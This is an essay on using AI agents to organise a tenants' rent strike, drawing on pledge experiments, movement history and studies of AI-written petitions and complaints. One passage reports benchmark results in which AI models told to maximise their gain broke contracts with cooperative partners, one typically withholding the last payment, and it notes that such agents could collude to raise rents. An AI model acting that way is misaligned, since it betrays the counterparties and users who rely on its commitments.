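People in these games risk small sums for a few minutes. The practical case for bonuses in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) still rests on lab experiments. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) added a pilot field experiment to lab work, but a pilot on funding environmental services provides little evidence about strikes. A clear target doesn't guarantee success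 either. According to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), human groups reach the target in only 50–60% of trials in games where a group that misses it will probably lose all its savings.

Cason and colleagues cite a finding that, on real crowdfunding sites, a campaign's chance of success doubles with each tenfold increase in its founder's Facebook friends. They also quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to fundraisers to begin with the people who are sure to give, then show the list of givers to those who are undecided. An agent can keep such a list up to date for 10,000 people, but it would have no friends among the tenants to ask first. It would probably do better to start with tenants who are well known in their buildings.

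There is much less evidence on strike votes. Like a pledge, a vote lets everybody see a count before anyone takes a risk. But a secret ballot measures how many people want a strike, and some of them may not be willing to join it themselves. Olson's union members, for example, voted to make dues compulsory but wouldn't pay them voluntarily. A vote can also underestimate turnout, since a worker who votes no out of fear may walk out once she learns that 80% voted yes. To predict turnout, an organizer should therefore ask people about their thresholds as well as their votes.

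### Where pledges break

Threshold models encouraged a hopeful account of the Arab uprisings, in which social media made it easier for people to discover how many others were ready to protest. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces this account to the assumption that protest is an assurance game, which people can win once exchanging information is easy enough. In a rent strike, the information also has to be true and hidden from the landlord, and tenants have to act on it.

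Anyone can make a false pledge. A reader commenting on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a post about refund bonuses, warned that some people will pledge to projects they don't care about, hoping to collect the bonus, and that others may try to sabotage the contract. A landlord could do more harm by registering 2,000 invented tenants. The agent would announce a strike of 3,000, and the 1,000 real strikers would not have the support they expected. The agent therefore needs proof that each pledge comes from a real tenant, and it should ask for that proof before asking for a threshold.

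Real people may not turn up either. Suppose 4,000 tenants each pledge to strike if at least 3,000 others do. If 90% keep their word, about 3,600 strike, which is enough. If fewer than about 75% do, too few strike to meet anyone's condition. At most 21% of the people who said they would come to the AI Village's evening event did, and at that rate fewer than 860 tenants would strike. A group with no pledges to spare is even more fragile. If each of the 100 people in the altered crowd expected 10% of the others to stay home, the largest turnout that satisfied everyone in it would be one person.

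An agent could estimate the dropout rate with a safer action first. It might ask everyone who has pledged to send the landlord a letter on the same day, and count the letters. More people will send a letter than withhold rent, so the agent should treat the count as an upper limit on participation in the rent strike. Tenants could make a firmer pledge by paying their rent into an escrow account controlled by a third party a few days before it is due. If fewer than 3,000 paid in, the third party would forward the money to the landlord on time, and nobody would have missed a payment. That would give the tenants much the same protection as Kickstarter's backers have.

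A leak could do more damage than a dropout, because a landlord could use the list of thresholds to choose whom to pressure. In the altered crowd, he would need to persuade only the person with threshold 0 to withdraw. No turnout would then meet the threshold of everyone taking part, so none of the 100 people would act. Real groups usually have more than one person willing to go first, but he could also use the list to decide whose leases not to renew. An agent can limit the harm by storing ranges instead of exact numbers and deleting the answers after the action.

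But deleting the answers makes the count harder to check, and whoever runs the count has a lot of power. An organizer determined to have a strike could report 3,100 pledges when there are 1,500, and one bribed by the landlord could report 1,500 when there are 3,100. The tenants wouldn't notice the first lie until the day of the strike, and they might never notice the second. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a game to study this problem among AI agents. The agents choose in turn whether to cooperate after seeing public reports of earlier choices, and corrupted reports can mislead them. In the paper's benchmark model, a player who sees less cooperation lowers her estimate of how many others will cooperate, and may therefore decide not to cooperate herself.

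One partial remedy is to give every member a random code and publish the codes of all who have pledged, so that the landlord would see only the codes. Each member could check that her own pledge was there, and an outside auditor could contact a sample of the others to make sure they exist.

Finally, an agent may pledge something that its member never agreed to. A North Carolina leasing office disowned its AI agent's rent extension even though it had put the agent in charge of its emails. A tenant whose agent guessed from her complaints that she would strike has even less reason to feel bound. The agent should ask her to state her threshold herself and to confirm it just before the pledges are released. This makes the count more accurate but much smaller. If tenants answer messages as rarely as voters answer campaign texts, the agent will hear from 500 to 1,000 of the 10,000, too few for anyone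 who will strike only if 3,000 others do.

### Contracts between AI agents

If each tenant had her own agent, the agents could negotiate the pledges among themselves. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can write agreements with each other and keep them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everybody does, the models averaged 7%. When they could propose contracts that paid players for cooperating, vote on them and sign the winning one, they averaged 80%.

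The same study tested something close to the pledge-matching procedure. Players could hand their decision to a mediator whose published plan depended on how many others had done the same. This brought the average to 70%. The researchers also tried a game in which players need only assurance that the others will cooperate, because cooperating is then their best choice too. Without help, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to find the better outcome. Today's best models are well ahead of both and may do better. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that such tools can support collusion. For instance, landlords' agents could agree to raise rents if enough other landlords did.

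Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, looked more closely at how the form of an agreement matters. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color, and one player starts with 14 red chips while the other starts with 14 blue ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. Players can promise to supply the chips for each other's moves and later break the promise. Six models played on 80 boards. Without contracts, they broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

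The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another AI model turned the contract into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of chips to transfer scored zero. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

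When the contract was written in ordinary language and an AI judge decided at each turn whether it covered a move, both players reached the goal only 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but players more often treated them as all they needed and made fewer of the extra trades that would have got them to the goal. This is a reason for a tenants' agent to write pledges as exact conditions, such as "withhold June rent if 3,000 others have paid into escrow by May 28", and to keep recruiting after people have signed.

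The contracts in CT-Bench are hard to break because software carries them out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that protection. The agents played a caterer and a customer who exchanged payments and deliveries over 11 weeks, and nothing forced either side to keep the contract. Three much newer models, told to maximize their own gain, broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the top of that range as the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet. When the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%. An agent's reliability therefore depends heavily on its instructions,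 and a tenant who joins a pledge run by agents can't see what the other tenants told theirs.

None of these experiments shows whether people would keep a pledge that their agents had negotiated. The agents played for points, in groups of two or three in the contract games, and none of them could lose a home. People may do worse than the agents because they are afraid, or better because they care what their neighbors think. CT-Bench's best results also came from contracts that took the decision away from the players. The nearest equivalent for tenants would be an agent that could access their bank accounts and withhold 3,000 rent payments at once. But a tenant who then received an eviction notice could still pay manually.

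## What movement history shows about cheap mobilization

Suppose the pledges work and 3,000 tenants withhold their rent on the same day. A week later, the landlord offers full refunds to the strikers in his newest buildings and files for eviction against the rest. The strikers have to agree on how to respond, and most of them have never decided anything together.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Tufekci argues that many movements that grew quickly online got stuck at this point. Tufekci, a sociologist who has joined and studied protests since the 1990s, compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. With their help, many more people reach the summit, but these climbers still lack the skills to handle a storm. AI agents would do even more of the work for a movement's members.

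### A year without buses in Montgomery

On Thursday, December 1, 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus. They had arrested others for the same thing, including 15-year-old Claudette Colvin that March. After each earlier arrest, local Black organizations discussed building a campaign around it and decided to wait. Parks was an experienced activist, and Edgar Nixon, who led the local NAACP branch, thought she could withstand the pressure. The organizers called a one-day bus boycott for Monday.

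Jo Ann Robinson, an English professor, spent the night at her college's duplicating machine with two students and made 52,000 leaflets calling for the Montgomery bus boycott. An AI agent could send that many messages in minutes. Montgomery's 68 Black organizations, including churches, women's groups and unions, helped get a leaflet to practically every Black home within a day.

The boycott held on Monday, a mass meeting decided to continue it, and it lasted more than a year. The boycotters needed another way to get to work, so they ran a car pool of about 325 private cars, with 43 dispatch stations and 42 pickup stations, from five in the morning until ten at night. For a time the city banned car pools as loitering. Tens of thousands of people walked, many of them for hours each day. The boycotters also had to raise money for fuel, fight the city in court, and respond to officials' threats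 and offers of small concessions. Attackers bombed Martin Luther King's house while his wife and baby daughter were inside.

Tufekci thinks the tedious work helped the boycotters get through this. People who meet several times a week to arrange rides learn whom they can rely on, how to settle an argument and who can speak for them. She calls these gains network internalities and thinks almost any shared task can produce them if it requires people to make decisions and trust each other with jobs. Over the next decade, the civil rights movement kept changing its tactics, from boycotts to sit-ins, freedom rides and citywide campaigns.

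Montgomery fits this account but doesn't prove it. The 68 organizations existed before the car pool did, so their members may already have known how to make decisions together. The Supreme Court also struck down bus segregation in November 1956, in a lawsuit in which Colvin was a plaintiff, so the boycott did not end segregation by itself.

A movement can make decisions without a strict chain of command. Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010) points out that local civil rights groups could generally veto national leaders' plans.

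### Large crowds that could not decide

On February 15, 2003, millions of people in 60 countries marched against the planned invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush said he would not "decide policy based upon a focus group", and the invasion began the next month. Tufekci had thought world leaders could not ignore so many people, but she later concluded that Bush had judged the marchers' power correctly. Organizers could already use the internet to assemble a huge march, so its size gave politicians little reason to expect trouble afterward. The 1963 March on Washington took six months to prepare, and its organizers planned in such detail that they kept mayonnaise out of the sandwiches in case it spoiled in the heat.

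Tufekci describes three capacities that can make a movement powerful. Narrative capacity is the ability to win attention for the movement's account of a problem. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual and bear the consequences. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to unseat politicians or change how institutions behave. She argues that Bush could dismiss the marches because they posed no electoral threat to him. But more organizing might not have stopped the Iraq War. Opponents of the Vietnam War had been protesting for years when Richard Nixon won reelection in a landslide in 1972.

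In Egypt, protesters gathered in Cairo's Tahrir Square on January 25, 2011, after hundreds of thousands of people had accepted a Facebook invitation. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 18 days into the uprising. During further clashes later that year, four young people, only two of them in Cairo, used Twitter and online spreadsheets to supply ten field hospitals. This kind of work had once required a large organization. The four once raised more than $40,000 in under five hours for surgical equipment to treat eye injuries.

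But when Mubarak fell, a military council took power, and the crowd had no way to negotiate with it or agree on a response. Each person could only stay or go home, and most went home within days. Activists later tried to occupy the square again with smaller crowds, and many boycotted the elections. In July 2013 the military seized power in a coup, and later killed more than 600 protesters in another Cairo square.

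Tufekci calls this pattern a tactical freeze. A movement that can't agree on a new tactic goes back to the one that first brought people together. She grants that having no leaders also protected the protesters. Mubarak's government invited Wael Ghonim, who had founded the Facebook page, to the presidential palace, probably to buy him off or intimidate him. Ghonim had no power over the crowd, so he couldn't have sold it out even if he had wanted to.

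The freeze is easiest to see in Istanbul in 2013, where protesters occupied Gezi Park to save it from development. The government offered to let a public vote decide the park's future. The protesters split into groups of several hundred and discussed the offer for about nine hours, but they had no rule for reaching a decision. Some began to take down their tents while others stayed, and then the police cleared the park. An AI agent could have summarized the discussion in a minute, but the protesters would still have needed a decision rule that most of them accepted.

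Occupy Wall Street began in June 2011 with a Canadian magazine's email to 90,000 subscribers, and within months it had spread to almost a thousand cities. Its slogan, "We are the 99 percent", helped make inequality a major topic in American politics. But one person could block a proposal at its assemblies, which made decisions very hard to reach. The movement largely dispersed after police cleared its camp in New York, though many of its supporters came together again in Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign.

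The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, also grew quickly without official leaders. After a television commentator's rant in February 2009, supporters organized protests mostly online, and more than half a million people attended over 500 rallies that April 15. Supporters then learned the rules of Congress in detail and challenged sitting Republicans in primaries. Their caucus in the House of Representatives grew to as many as 60 members. The Tea Party had wealthy donors, but it also wanted to win elections, a goal many in Occupy distrusted. A movement that organizes online can therefore still build an organization, even though online tools let it skip that work.

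### How protesters in Nepal chose a leader

Nepal's protesters made a decision within days. They were protesting corruption, unemployment and inequality (Prakash, *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z*, 2026). On September 8, 2025, the first day of protest, 19 people died in a crackdown. Rioters attacked government buildings the next day, and the government fell. IANS's *Nepal* (2026) puts the death toll for the two days at 77.

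The youth group Hami Nepal then held a debate about the country's next leader on Discord, a chat platform used mainly by gamers. According to Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’*, more than 10,000 people took part, many of them Nepalis abroad, and about 6,000 more watched on YouTube. One participant told BOOM that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening, that anyone who raised a hand could speak, and that polls ran during the debate. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports that Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won a poll there with 50% of the votes. Hami Nepal's leaders persuaded the president and the army chief to appoint her, according to StratNews Global, and she led the country until the election on March 5, 2026.

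This result is much better than one would expect from Tufekci's other cases, but the circumstances helped. The government had already fallen, and the president and the army needed a way out of the crisis. The protesters had to choose only one person, which is much easier than agreeing on a program. An existing group with more than 160,000 members ran the debate and negotiated for them. The poll is still weak evidence of what Nepal's roughly 30 million people wanted, because foreigners and people using several accounts could join the chat server where it was held.

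The protesters' electoral success also relied on an existing organization, the Rastriya Swatantra Party, which was founded in 2022 and won almost two-thirds of the seats in March. Six months later, IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026) reported that the older parties had declined sharply but the economy had changed little. Injured protesters and bereaved families told The Kathmandu Post (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics*, 2026) that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised. One 25-year-old whom police had shot on the first day was still in the hospital. It is too early to know whether the movement can make the new government keep its promises.

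### Action that needs no lasting organization

Some campaigns can win without building an organization. *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), by the writer Clay Shirky, argues that institutions exist partly because coordinating people takes a lot of time, effort and money. When coordination becomes much easier, loose groups can do things that no institution would have found worth managing. *Digitally Enabled Social Change* (2011), a study of online petitions, boycotts and letter-writing campaigns by the sociologists Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport, found that one or two people could often run a campaign that would once have needed an organization. Earl and Kimport compared the power of such campaigns to a flash flood, which can have its effect and then disappear. On this view, a petition can succeed even if its signers never meet again.

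In 2012, many websites went dark for a day to protest an American copyright bill, and thousands of people called members of Congress. Almost every member who had supported the bill turned against it, and it soon died. But Google and Tumblr had offered visitors a free call to their representatives, so Tufekci suspects that the companies' opposition may have mattered more than the grassroots movement. She expects Congress to take such calls less seriously in the future.

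*The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), by the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg, describes another way to act without a strong organization. In collective action, as the paper describes it, an organization persuades people to adopt a common identity and coordinates what they do. In connective action, people share a message in their own words through their own networks, and digital platforms do much of the coordinating. Occupy's slogan suited this because anyone could post a story about their own debts or lost job under it. Free riding is less of a problem here, as with the online complaints that Bimber and colleagues described. The paper also describes a mixed form in which organizations supply tools and stay in the background, as a tenant association with an agent could.

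Whether a group can do without an organization depends largely on what its opponent can do next. If the city needs to be pressed only once to inspect a landlord's records, a large number of complaints may be enough. In a rent strike, the landlord can wait, sue, or offer half the strikers a separate deal, and the strikers will have to respond each time.

### Why more movements are failing

A few famous cases can't show whether movements in general have become stronger or weaker. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) analyzed 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they reached their goal within a year of their peak. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached a high of 65% in the 1990s but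 has been below 34% since 2010.

Chenoweth considered several explanations, such as more resilient governments and weaker American support for democracy, but put most of the blame on the campaigns themselves. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of noncooperation, which can do more economic damage. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. They organized more through social media, which helped them assemble crowds quickly but left them less able to plan, negotiate and sustain pressure.

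Online organizing can't fully explain why nonviolent campaigns succeed less often, because armed campaigns have also become less successful, with only 8% succeeding since 2010. The number of new nonviolent campaigns also rose, from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. If the success rate had fallen from half to a third between those decades, the number of victories would still have risen slightly, from 30 to 32. Easier mobilization might lower the success rate by letting more weak campaigns begin, without making any campaign weaker.

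The definition of success matters too, since Egypt's 2011 uprising counts as a success despite the later coup. Occupy isn't in the data because it didn't try to overthrow the government. The tenants' campaign is most like campaigns for reform, such as those over wages. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports that these campaigns are now defeated outright more often and win fewer partial concessions, although the share that get everything they want has stayed about the same.

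By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what opponents had learned. Successful movements had done four things:

- They attracted large numbers of people from different parts of society.
- They won over people whose cooperation the government needed. In Serbia in 2000, police pretended not to hear an order to fire on protesters.
- They made violence against them backfire by turning the public against the government.
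- They changed tactics, for instance from marches to staying home from work, to build pressure while limiting the risk.

Governments adapted in four ways. They kept soldiers, police and business elites loyal through payments, indoctrination and purges. They tried to control information. Myanmar's military rulers, for example, cut off Facebook to stop people from organizing, then restored it long enough for news of an atrocity to frighten them. They punished selected people on charges such as terrorism instead of attacking whole crowds in public. They also divided movements by infiltrating them or stirring up conflicts between groups. A landlord could copy some of this by paying a rent strike's leader to quit, evicting one striker over an unrelated lease violation and offering refunds to only some buildings.

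Chenoweth thinks AI could help movements respond. It could map an opponent's supporters and funding, spot signs of a security threat, translate, draft messages and legal documents, and look for weaknesses in a plan before anyone takes a risk. In Russia's 2018 elections, for example, activists used an algorithm to search more polling-station video than any group of volunteers could have watched, and found hundreds of instances of ballot stuffing.

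These proposals came partly from a workshop with activists and technologists. Chenoweth wants a way to measure whether such tools help. A movement that gives its plans to a commercial AI system may expose them to its opponents. An AI coach that has learned from the past 125 years might also recommend tactics that governments now know how to defeat. Chenoweth hopes AI will free organizers' time for deliberation, which people still have to do themselves.

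Gezi Park showed that a very large crowd may be unable to make a decision. But history can't establish that tedious work creates the ability to decide, because nobody assigned some movements to use leaflets and others to use Twitter, and the movements faced different opponents. Tufekci says she chose her examples to illustrate her ideas. Many slow campaigns from before the internet must also have failed without becoming famous, which makes slow organizing look more effective than it was.

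### Building a group that can hold together

The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilizing, which means getting people to act, from organizing, which means developing their ability to lead. An agent that asks 10,000 tenants to send a letter is mobilizing them, while an organizer who asks one tenant to run a meeting in her building and then talks with her about how it went is organizing. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared local chapters of two national associations and found that the most active ones did both. Chapters that only mobilized trained few people to recruit others or plan the next campaign.

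Much research on AI and democracy looks for better ways to combine people's opinions. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that this research overlooks how groups form. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, who held that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognize it and act together to solve it. Like Lazar and Cuéllar, they expect members' interests to change along the way, so counting opinions can't replace the work of building the group.

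Their main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centers, rural white workers and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim groups, the barbershops and part of the rural membership approved. The coalition stayed together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-vote majority in the state senate.

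Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings in which members practiced negotiating with each other. ISAIAH's organizers met for four hours every other week, and its leaders met for three hours a month. This account relies heavily on the coalition's former director, and other coalitions may have met just as often and still split, but it shows roughly how much time such meetings take. If one tenant from each of 200 buildings spent three hours a month in them, the total would be 7,200 hours a year, more than four times the time it would take to talk to all 10,000 tenants once. An agent could save most of the time spent talking to tenants individually, but little of the time spent in meetings.

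AI can also make a group larger but weaker. Farrell and Han worry that campaigns that use it to send each kind of voter a different appeal may bring together people with little in common. An agent organizing a tenants' strike could tell families that the strike is about repairs and students that it is about refunds. Both might join, but a refund offer from the landlord would quickly divide them. The agent should tell each group what the others want before they sign up.

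### What to hand over

If Tufekci is right, the tenants should keep the jobs that make them decide things together and learn to trust each other. Running a duplicating machine all night taught Robinson little about that, so an agent could safely have done it. Giving an agent the whole car pool would have been riskier, because the boycotters met constantly to keep it going. For the tenants, the work could be divided like this:

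| Task | What an agent can do | What tenants should keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding members** | Search records, translate and send messages | Talk to neighbors and hear their doubts |
| **Running a strike fund** | Keep accounts and flag errors | Decide who gets help and settle complaints |
| **Holding meetings** | Set dates, take notes and summarize | Lead the discussion, argue and vote |
| **Negotiating** | Check figures and draft terms | Choose representatives and accept or reject a deal |
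| **Changing tactics** | List options and test them for weaknesses | Decide what to do and who will bear the risk |

Even tasks that are safe to give an agent can be worth leaving to people. Many people start with a small job, such as calling the neighbors on their floor, before they are willing to run a meeting. If the agent always makes the calls because it is faster, those people may never start.

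The tenants also need to practice making decisions together before the landlord makes his first offer. They could begin months earlier with a less important decision, such as which repair to demand first, and use it to settle who may vote and how many votes are enough. Those who lose will find out, while nobody's home is at risk, whether they can accept the result.

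## What AI tools have done for petitioners, complainants and organizers

Long before any rent strike, some of the tenants will ask AI to help them write, for example, a petition for the city council to investigate the landlord or a complaint about an overcharge. Researchers studying similar uses have found that AI help made petitions longer and better written but didn't win them more support. It does seem to have made complaints to financial companies more likely to succeed.

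### Better petitions with no more support

Change.org is a website where anyone can post a petition and collect signatures. In 2023 it added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to turn a short description of a cause into a full draft. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 to see what difference the tool made.

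They could not simply compare petitions that used AI with petitions that didn't. People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. Instead they took advantage of the way Change.org launched the tool. Everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada could use it from October 2, 2023, but Australians had to wait until late December. Petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before, so Australia shows roughly what would have happened elsewhere without the tool. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

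*effect of access = change in the countries with the tool − change in Australia*

For example, if the share of successful petitions had risen by 5 percentage points in the first three countries and 2 in Australia, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The researchers compared the eleven weeks of unequal access with 65 weeks before anyone had the tool, leaving out the six months in between, when Change.org was testing it on some users. They measured the effect of having the tool, whether or not people used it, but they estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had it.

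The median petition grew from 110 words to 164, a 49% increase, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Short verbs like "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Petitions also became 23% more similar in meaning, based on comparisons of every pair posted in the same country and week. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool much higher for writing quality and persuasiveness.

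The researchers counted a petition as having gained initial support if it reached 10 signatures, or if at least one supporter commented on it within 30 days. These are low bars, but only 39% of petitions reached 10 signatures and only 35% ever got a comment. A higher bar would also have favored causes that affect many people, since a few dozen signatures may be enough to settle a neighborhood dispute. The number of victories would have been a poor measure because petition writers declare their own. Only 1.4% of petitions were declared victories, including some that nobody had signed.

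By these measures the tool didn't help. The share of petitions with a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. This isn't clear evidence of harm, but any benefit was probably small. The share that reached 10 signatures didn't improve either. The number of people who wrote petitions was about what the researchers would have expected without the tool, so a rush of inexperienced writers can't explain the result. The lack of an increase also suggests that the work of writing wasn't what kept most people from starting a petition.

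The researchers also looked at 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. Among those who got the tool between their first and second petitions, 40.5% received a comment on the first and 35.7% on the second. Second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times, and probably among those who never had it, so the drop is weak evidence that the tool did harm. People whose first petition had failed, who might have had the most to gain from better writing, did no better with the tool than without it.

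### Why better writing didn't help

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool improved the wording of petitions but not their substance. It had no information about the writer's community beyond a short description, and titles became less specific. A tenant's "Stop charging us for a broken elevator" might become "Establish fair housing standards". Another reason they suggest is that readers may distrust a petition that sounds like AI, although Change.org didn't tell them that AI might have written it.

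The third explanation is that people may feel less attached to a petition they didn't write and do less to promote it. Promotion matters because people usually find petitions through friends, social media or the news, rarely by browsing the site. The researchers could not see who shared what, so they could not test this.

It does fit another of their findings. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to do better. Afterward, good writing predicted success much less well, and in some analyses it predicted failure. Writing well used to take effort, which made it a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because people who don't care wouldn't make the effort. Someone who spent an evening writing a petition probably also spent the next day asking friends to sign it. If the asking brought in the signatures, a tool that replaced only the writing would have made petitions read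 better without getting them more signatures.

The tool may also have helped individual petitioners without helping petitioners as a whole. Readers had no more time for petitions than before, so if every petition improved, none would stand out. The study measured the effect on the whole site, so it doesn't show how much a petitioner would have gained from being the only one with the tool.

The drafts came from a 2023 model, and today's models write much better. But the raters already preferred petitions from the period with the tool, so better prose alone probably wouldn't change the result. The study tested a drafting tool, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do at finding the people affected and asking them to sign. By early 2026, Change.org's home page no longer gave some visitors the choice of starting a petition without AI.

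### Complaints that a company has to answer

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints about banks, lenders and other financial firms to those firms, which must respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1.1 million of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if a commercial AI detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was. The share counted as AI-written rose from almost nothing before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human-written.

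People who used AI might have had stronger cases to begin with. To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used two instrumental variables from each complainant's ZIP code: how many households had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predict whether someone uses AI, but a company has no obvious reason to consider either when it decides a complaint. Controlling for each complaint's subject, the researchers estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.9 to 8.9).

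This estimate assumes that the two facts affect relief only through AI use. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption, but something else about these neighborhoods could have started to affect relief afterward. The analysis also suggests that the people who used AI were otherwise less likely to get relief.

The researchers then ran three experiments in which 1,010 people imagined they handled complaints for a company. Each read several real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts, and rated how likely they would be to offer money. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments. In the third, where editing did not lengthen the complaints, it raised the rating by 0.17 points, so extra length may account for part of the effect. Most participants had worked in finance, but the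 offers they rated were hypothetical.

*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) reports an average payout of $1,470 per successful complaint. If every extra success from AI help brought that much, the help would be worth roughly $100 per complaint. The true figure is probably lower, because companies often grant relief that isn't money. But the person who complains keeps whatever she wins, so she has no reason to wait for somebody else to complain. By comparison, a tenant whose effort raises everyone's chance of a $200 refund by 0.01 percentage points can expect to gain only 2 cents from it.

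### Why a complaint can gain where a petition doesn't

If AI help had raised a petition's chance of getting a comment by 6.9 points, and half of petitions had used it, the share with a comment would have risen by about 3.5 points. The Change.org study makes a rise above 1.3 points unlikely, so the two results probably reflect a real difference. The two kinds of writing do different work:

| | Petition on Change.org | Complaint to a financial company |
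|---|---|---|
| **Who reads it** | Anyone who comes across it | An employee who handles complaints |
| **Must they respond?** | No | Yes |
| **What the text must do** | Make strangers care | Explain one person's case |
| **Work left after posting** | Finding people to sign | Little, unless the company asks for more |
| **Share written with AI** | More than half | Less than a tenth |

A clear account of what happened helps the employee who has to decide a complaint, and that employee can give relief to one person without refusing another. A petition competes for attention with everything else its readers could look at. Its success also depends on what its writer does next, whereas a complaint will still get an answer if the person who sent it loses interest.

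In the experiments, however, people offered more for the same facts when the complaint was better written. Part of the gain from using AI may therefore depend on other people's complaints being badly written, and could shrink as more of them use it. The two studies' results may differ partly because AI was already common in petitions but still rare in complaints.

Some signs of strain have appeared since then. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) found that the share of American complaints closed with a payment has been falling. The paper doesn't attribute this to AI, and a change in what people complain about could produce the same trend. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (2026), its chief operating officer, Harris, wrote that AI had helped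 some people explain themselves, particularly those with language or literacy problems. But in a small sample of replies to the service's initial assessments, up to a third appeared to rely heavily on AI, and some took staff a long time to check. In the worst cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

The tenants should still expect AI to help them more with individual complaints than with a single petition, as long as an agency has to answer each complaint. If all 10,000 tenants complain, reading the complaints will be a lot of work for the agency.

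### British councils and the cost of reading

In Britain, residents can object to a proposed building, and the local council has to consider their objections. Several companies now sell AI help with objecting. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, which charges £45, and PlanningObjection.com, which charges £99. The law firm Pinsent Masons says Objector's fee covers letters, reports, a video and speeches. One of Objector's founders says it "levels the playing field" for people who can't afford a planning consultant.

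That hope is reasonable, but it comes from a seller's description, not a measured result. *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)* quotes a bolder claim from PlanningObjection.com, that every objection a council receives strengthens its case for refusal. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* disputes this on the grounds that planning officers give a point the same consideration whether people raise it once or dozens of times. A hundred letters about traffic should therefore count for little more than one good letter. If that is right, a customer who persuades her neighbors to buy the same letter is mostly wasting their money.

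The extra letters still take time to read. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign sent at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails, apparently all written with AI, about one housing scheme. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement.

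The few overall figures are less striking than these cases. Freedom of information requests to Telford & Wrekin Council rose by 6% in a year, to 1,338. That is about 76 more requests, and officials can't be sure how many of them came from AI. Merton Council reported a 7% rise. The length and complexity of each request may be a bigger burden than the number of requests.

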